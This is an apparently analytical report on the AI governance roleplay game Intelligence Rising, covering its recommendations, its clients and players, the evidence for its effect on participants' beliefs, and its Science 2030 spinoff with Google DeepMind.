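Their main recommendations are:

- **Planning:** Decision-makers should expect rapid change and allow for a lot of uncertainty, even a few years ahead.
- **Cooperation:** States and companies should work together on safety, starting from risks they all recognise. They will eventually need binding agreements that they can verify technically.
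- **Regulation:** Governments should consider strict rules before there is scientific consensus or compelling evidence of harm. They should also consider covering chip makers and their own AI research.
- **Nationalisation:** Governments should study this option early and prepare safeguards, so that they don't have to improvise in a crisis.

The case for cooperation is the best supported, because games with very different plots supported it and the problem does not depend on one rule. The case for nationalisation is weaker because it rests partly on China's success in the game, where the rules and the players made it easier to control companies. Preparing for nationalisation could still be sensible, since improvising it would be worse.

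Gruetzemacher and colleagues also want other teams to design and run their own games, including narrower ones on specific risks. This would help show which results depend on the facilitators, which more games with the same three people would not do.

AI players could make it cheap to run hundreds of games, changing one rule at a time. League and Dawson favour experiments like this, but warn that repeating a game with the same model also repeats its biases. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that language models playing an idealised AI race could remember the rules well but still lose track of the game or miscalculate expected payoffs. Changing the format of their answers could also change their later moves under the same rules.

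## Who has played and what it has achieved

The designers of Intelligence Rising want to reach people who make decisions about AI, or who soon will. They have had more success with the second group. Of the 43 games in the study, 19 were for university courses, student groups or training programmes, and only four were for AI companies. The appendix in which Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the games gives these totals:

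| Client | Games | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| University courses | 7 | 7 |
| Think tanks and NGOs | 7 | 4 |
| Student groups | 6 | 3 |
| Training courses outside universities | 6 | 4 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 5 | 1 |
| AI companies | 4 | 2 |
| Academic groups | 3 | 0 |
| Insurance companies | 2 | 1 |
| Other | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 22 |

The study's main text describes all five conference games as unpaid, but its appendix lists one of them, held in the United States in March 2023, as paid.

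Nearly half of the games (21) were for clients in the UK. Seven were in the United States, three in Belgium, two in Sweden, and one each in France and Singapore. The other eight were fully remote. None of the listed locations is in China, although two of the usual four teams are Chinese.

Most players already knew a good deal about AI. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training for such work. A further 14 games had at least a couple of players from one of these groups, which leaves at most four games without any such players. The facilitators found clients mainly by word of mouth, so they tended to reach people already interested in AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues plausibly argue that this expertise made the games more realistic, but it also means that the players often already knew about AI risk,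 which the game was meant to make people aware of.

### How sessions differ

A typical session had 8 to 12 players who already knew one another. Conference games had 20 to 60 players, mostly strangers. Colleagues who play together can continue the discussion at work the next day, which is harder for conference players because they work for different organisations.

Players with technical backgrounds often concentrated on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business were more interested in how to govern AI or how the market would develop. Over the four years, players arrived knowing more about AI safety and became more confident in their roles, so they spent more of the game on the difficult parts of racing and cooperation.

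The facilitators wrote a report for the client after about a quarter of the games. One academic partner spread a game over three sessions and added a seminar, according to Technology Strategy Roleplay's *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024). This format gives students time to think between turns, which the usual four-hour session doesn't. The charity also tried games in several languages with new facilitators in the UK and the EU.

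### Have governments played?

Officials have very probably played Intelligence Rising, but the charity's annual report, the 43-game study and the later article on its work with Google DeepMind do not name any session with them.

In the annual report for November 2022 to April 2024, the trustees list government AI policy and foresight teams among the charity's clients. They add that participants in the roughly 20 games of that period included people from government. Brammer, Vora and colleagues later reported in *Science 2030* that more than 250 people had taken part in Intelligence Rising, some of them from governments. Neither document names a department or gives the number of officials who took part, so it is unclear whether they were senior, or whether they played as a team or joined a mixed group.

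The study's appendix has no category for governments. One of the three games marked "other" could have been for a government client, but all three took place before the charity existed. Government sessions could also be missing from the study, because it covers only three facilitators and leaves out games with the policy tree. The charity had at least eight facilitators by spring 2024, four of them still in training.

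The figure of 250 participants looks low. Even if every game in the study had been played by the smallest group reported, the total would be 252 (38 × 4 + 5 × 20), though this counts some people more than once. The figure may cover only games since the charity's founding. The charity estimated that it had about 150 participants from 11 clients in its first 17 months, by multiplying 19 recorded games by an assumed average of eight players.

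Officials and researchers from CSER did meet in Singapore in September 2018, when the game was still free-form. *A Shared Fate* (Kong, Harjani and Lim, 2019) describes a three-day workshop on risk and AI that CSER organised with a Singapore government foresight centre and another Cambridge institute. Participants talked at length about games as a way to communicate risk, but the paper does not mention an AI roleplay. The only Singapore game in the 43-game study was for a student group two years later.

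In March 2025, Gruetzemacher told Axios that he wanted to bring the game to people in Washington, especially members of the Trump administration. He hoped it would help them see coordination on AI development as a matter of national security. This suggests he had not yet reached the US audience he most wanted.

### The high-stakes games and the film

The charity also helped design and run a series of "high-stakes" games with an AI consultancy that the trustees do not name. The aim was to bring together people from industry, government and civil society. Two games had taken place by April 2024, and the partners had scheduled the third and last for July.

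The partnership was also meant to produce a documentary. The charity pledged up to £200,000 to a company called Nice Light and paid £150,000 of it in October 2023, using donations that three philanthropic organisations had given for the purpose. The trustees do not name the film, but it is probably the 2026 documentary "Intelligence Rising". The payment was more than three-quarters of the charity's spending in its first 17 months. Everything else, including the ordinary games, cost about £42,500.

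A film can reach many more people than a game for a dozen players, but Avin argued for roleplay partly because the audience takes part. Since a film's audience only watches, the documentary's success wouldn't show that playing the game works.

### Changes of mind

The facilitators say that playing can greatly change people's beliefs about AI, which they had not expected when they started. Players became more willing to discuss very large changes from AI, a subject that can seem too speculative at work. Many also became humbler about planning after seeing other teams wreck a sensible strategy. They paid more attention to cybersecurity and computing power, and better understood why governments and companies behave as they do.

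Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe these only as impressions, formed while talking to players during and just after the games. Players are likely to be enthusiastic at the end of an exciting afternoon, particularly when talking to the person who ran it. The facilitators also had reason to hope their own game worked.

The designers chose the fast timeline partly to convince players that real progress might be faster than they had thought, which is one of the reported changes. If players did come to believe this, the game was persuasive, but that doesn't show the belief is correct.

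Players' concerns also changed during the game, usually from data privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in the first few turns to catastrophic risks later. Gruetzemacher and colleagues see this as a sign that the game broadens players' views. But the change may come from the order of events, because the AI in the game becomes more dangerous with every level of the technology tree. Players would have had to change their focus even if they had learned nothing.

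Players often objected to stories in which a single company became rich enough to control the future. The facilitators suspect that this was partly a failure of imagination, citing the power of the East India Company in the 1700s. The players may have had a better sense of how markets and governments would respond. Either way, their resistance is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that players don't simply adopt the designers' views.

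At least one player liked the game enough to build another. The guide *AGI development role playing game* came out of a session with several effective altruism groups and describes a version for 8 to 20 players, with five rounds that each cover three years. This shows that the format can spread without the charity's help, though in this case it spread among people who were already interested.

### Better evidence

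The team has been collecting better evidence for years. CSER says that players fill in surveys before and after a game, and that facilitators add observations and assessments. In June 2024, the trustees wrote that they had yet to formally publish findings from impact evaluations going back to 2019. One paper in preparation was to examine how well the game communicates catastrophic risks from AI, and how it affects players' attitudes, knowledge and behaviour. In February 2025, Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that the research, which uses surveys and interviews, was still under way.

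Surveys before and after a game would be better evidence than the facilitators' impressions, but they would still leave much doubt. Players who have just spent four hours on AI risk can guess which answers the organisers hope for, and any change in their views may fade within weeks.

A stronger study would recruit people who want to play and randomly choose who plays now and who waits. Everyone would answer the same questions at the start, just after the first games and about six months later, before the second group plays. Some of those waiting could attend a lecture on the same material, which would show whether playing has any effect beyond that of a lecture.

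The charity could probably run such a study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate effect (half a standard deviation), researchers usually need about 64 people in each group. At 8 to 12 players per game, the first group would need six to eight games, or somewhat more because people in the same game go through the same story and their answers are likely to shift together. The charity ran about 20 games in its first 17 months.

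Even this would only measure beliefs. Kong and colleagues report that participants in the Singapore workshop raised a similar concern, asking whether telling an organisation about a risk leads to any action. For Intelligence Rising, the most useful evidence would be about decisions that players control at work. For example, if staff at an AI company play a game in which a rival steals their research, does the company then spend more on security than it had planned?

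There are too few very senior players for a trial, so one well-documented case would be more useful than another survey. It would need a decision made after the session, a participant who credits the game for that decision, and some record of what that person thought beforehand. Neither the annual report nor the 43-game study describes such a case. The achievements the trustees list are mostly the charity's own activities, such as running games, training facilitators and forming partnerships.

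The facilitators themselves think incentives matter more than information. If they are right, a workshop is less likely to affect policy, because it mainly provides information. It could still help if it persuades the few people who can change those incentives.

### Science 2030

In 2024, the trustees mostly planned to expand the existing game. They wanted to hire facilitators in more regions and languages, try new markets and look into setting up a research unit. The Charity Commission register entry, which has accounts to April 2025, names Intelligence Rising as the charity's primary activity and mentions no other game.

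Science 2030 is a more distinct addition, which Google DeepMind designed with the charity to explore how AI may affect science and society. Avin and Anine Andresen, who had also worked on Intelligence Rising, wrote the article about Science 2030 with Zoë Brammer and Ankur Vora.

Brammer and colleagues argue that policy papers, roundtables and formal government requests for information are often too slow or vague for AI. They find forecasts and written scenarios useful, but say neither forces people to deal with the messiness of human decisions. They chose science partly because Google DeepMind believes it could be the most consequential use of AI.

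They also apply the five conditions for roleplay from the 2020 paper. Science easily meets the condition that many organisations have to work together, because researchers depend on funders, policymakers and company laboratories with different incentives, timelines and ethical standards. The condition that decision-makers are in conflict seems to fit less well. A funder and a university may disagree about priorities, but they are unlikely to attack each other. Science 2030 may therefore produce fewer of the surprising moves that the designers of Intelligence Rising valued, although its players may find the disagreements more familiar.

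According to SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026), the partners planned to present Science 2030 on 2 June 2026 with the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds ambitious research. The programme describes the game as a way to "windtunnel" the next five years of AI for science, which means testing plans under simulated conditions. The 40-minute session was far too short for a game like Intelligence Rising. Instead, the audience was to take part in a live horizon-scanning exercise, looking for early signs of risks and opportunities.

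The collaboration is the best-documented sign that the charity's work has influenced an AI company. Staff at Google DeepMind knew about Intelligence Rising and thought the method was worth adopting, but this doesn't show that the charity changed how the company develops AI. Science may also be a more comfortable subject for the company than a race between AI developers, since the game gives as much attention to breakthroughs as to risks.

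Science 2030's shorter timeline has a clear advantage, because by 2030 researchers will be able to compare what its players expected with what happened, if someone keeps good records of the games. A game of Intelligence Rising can run well into the 2030s.
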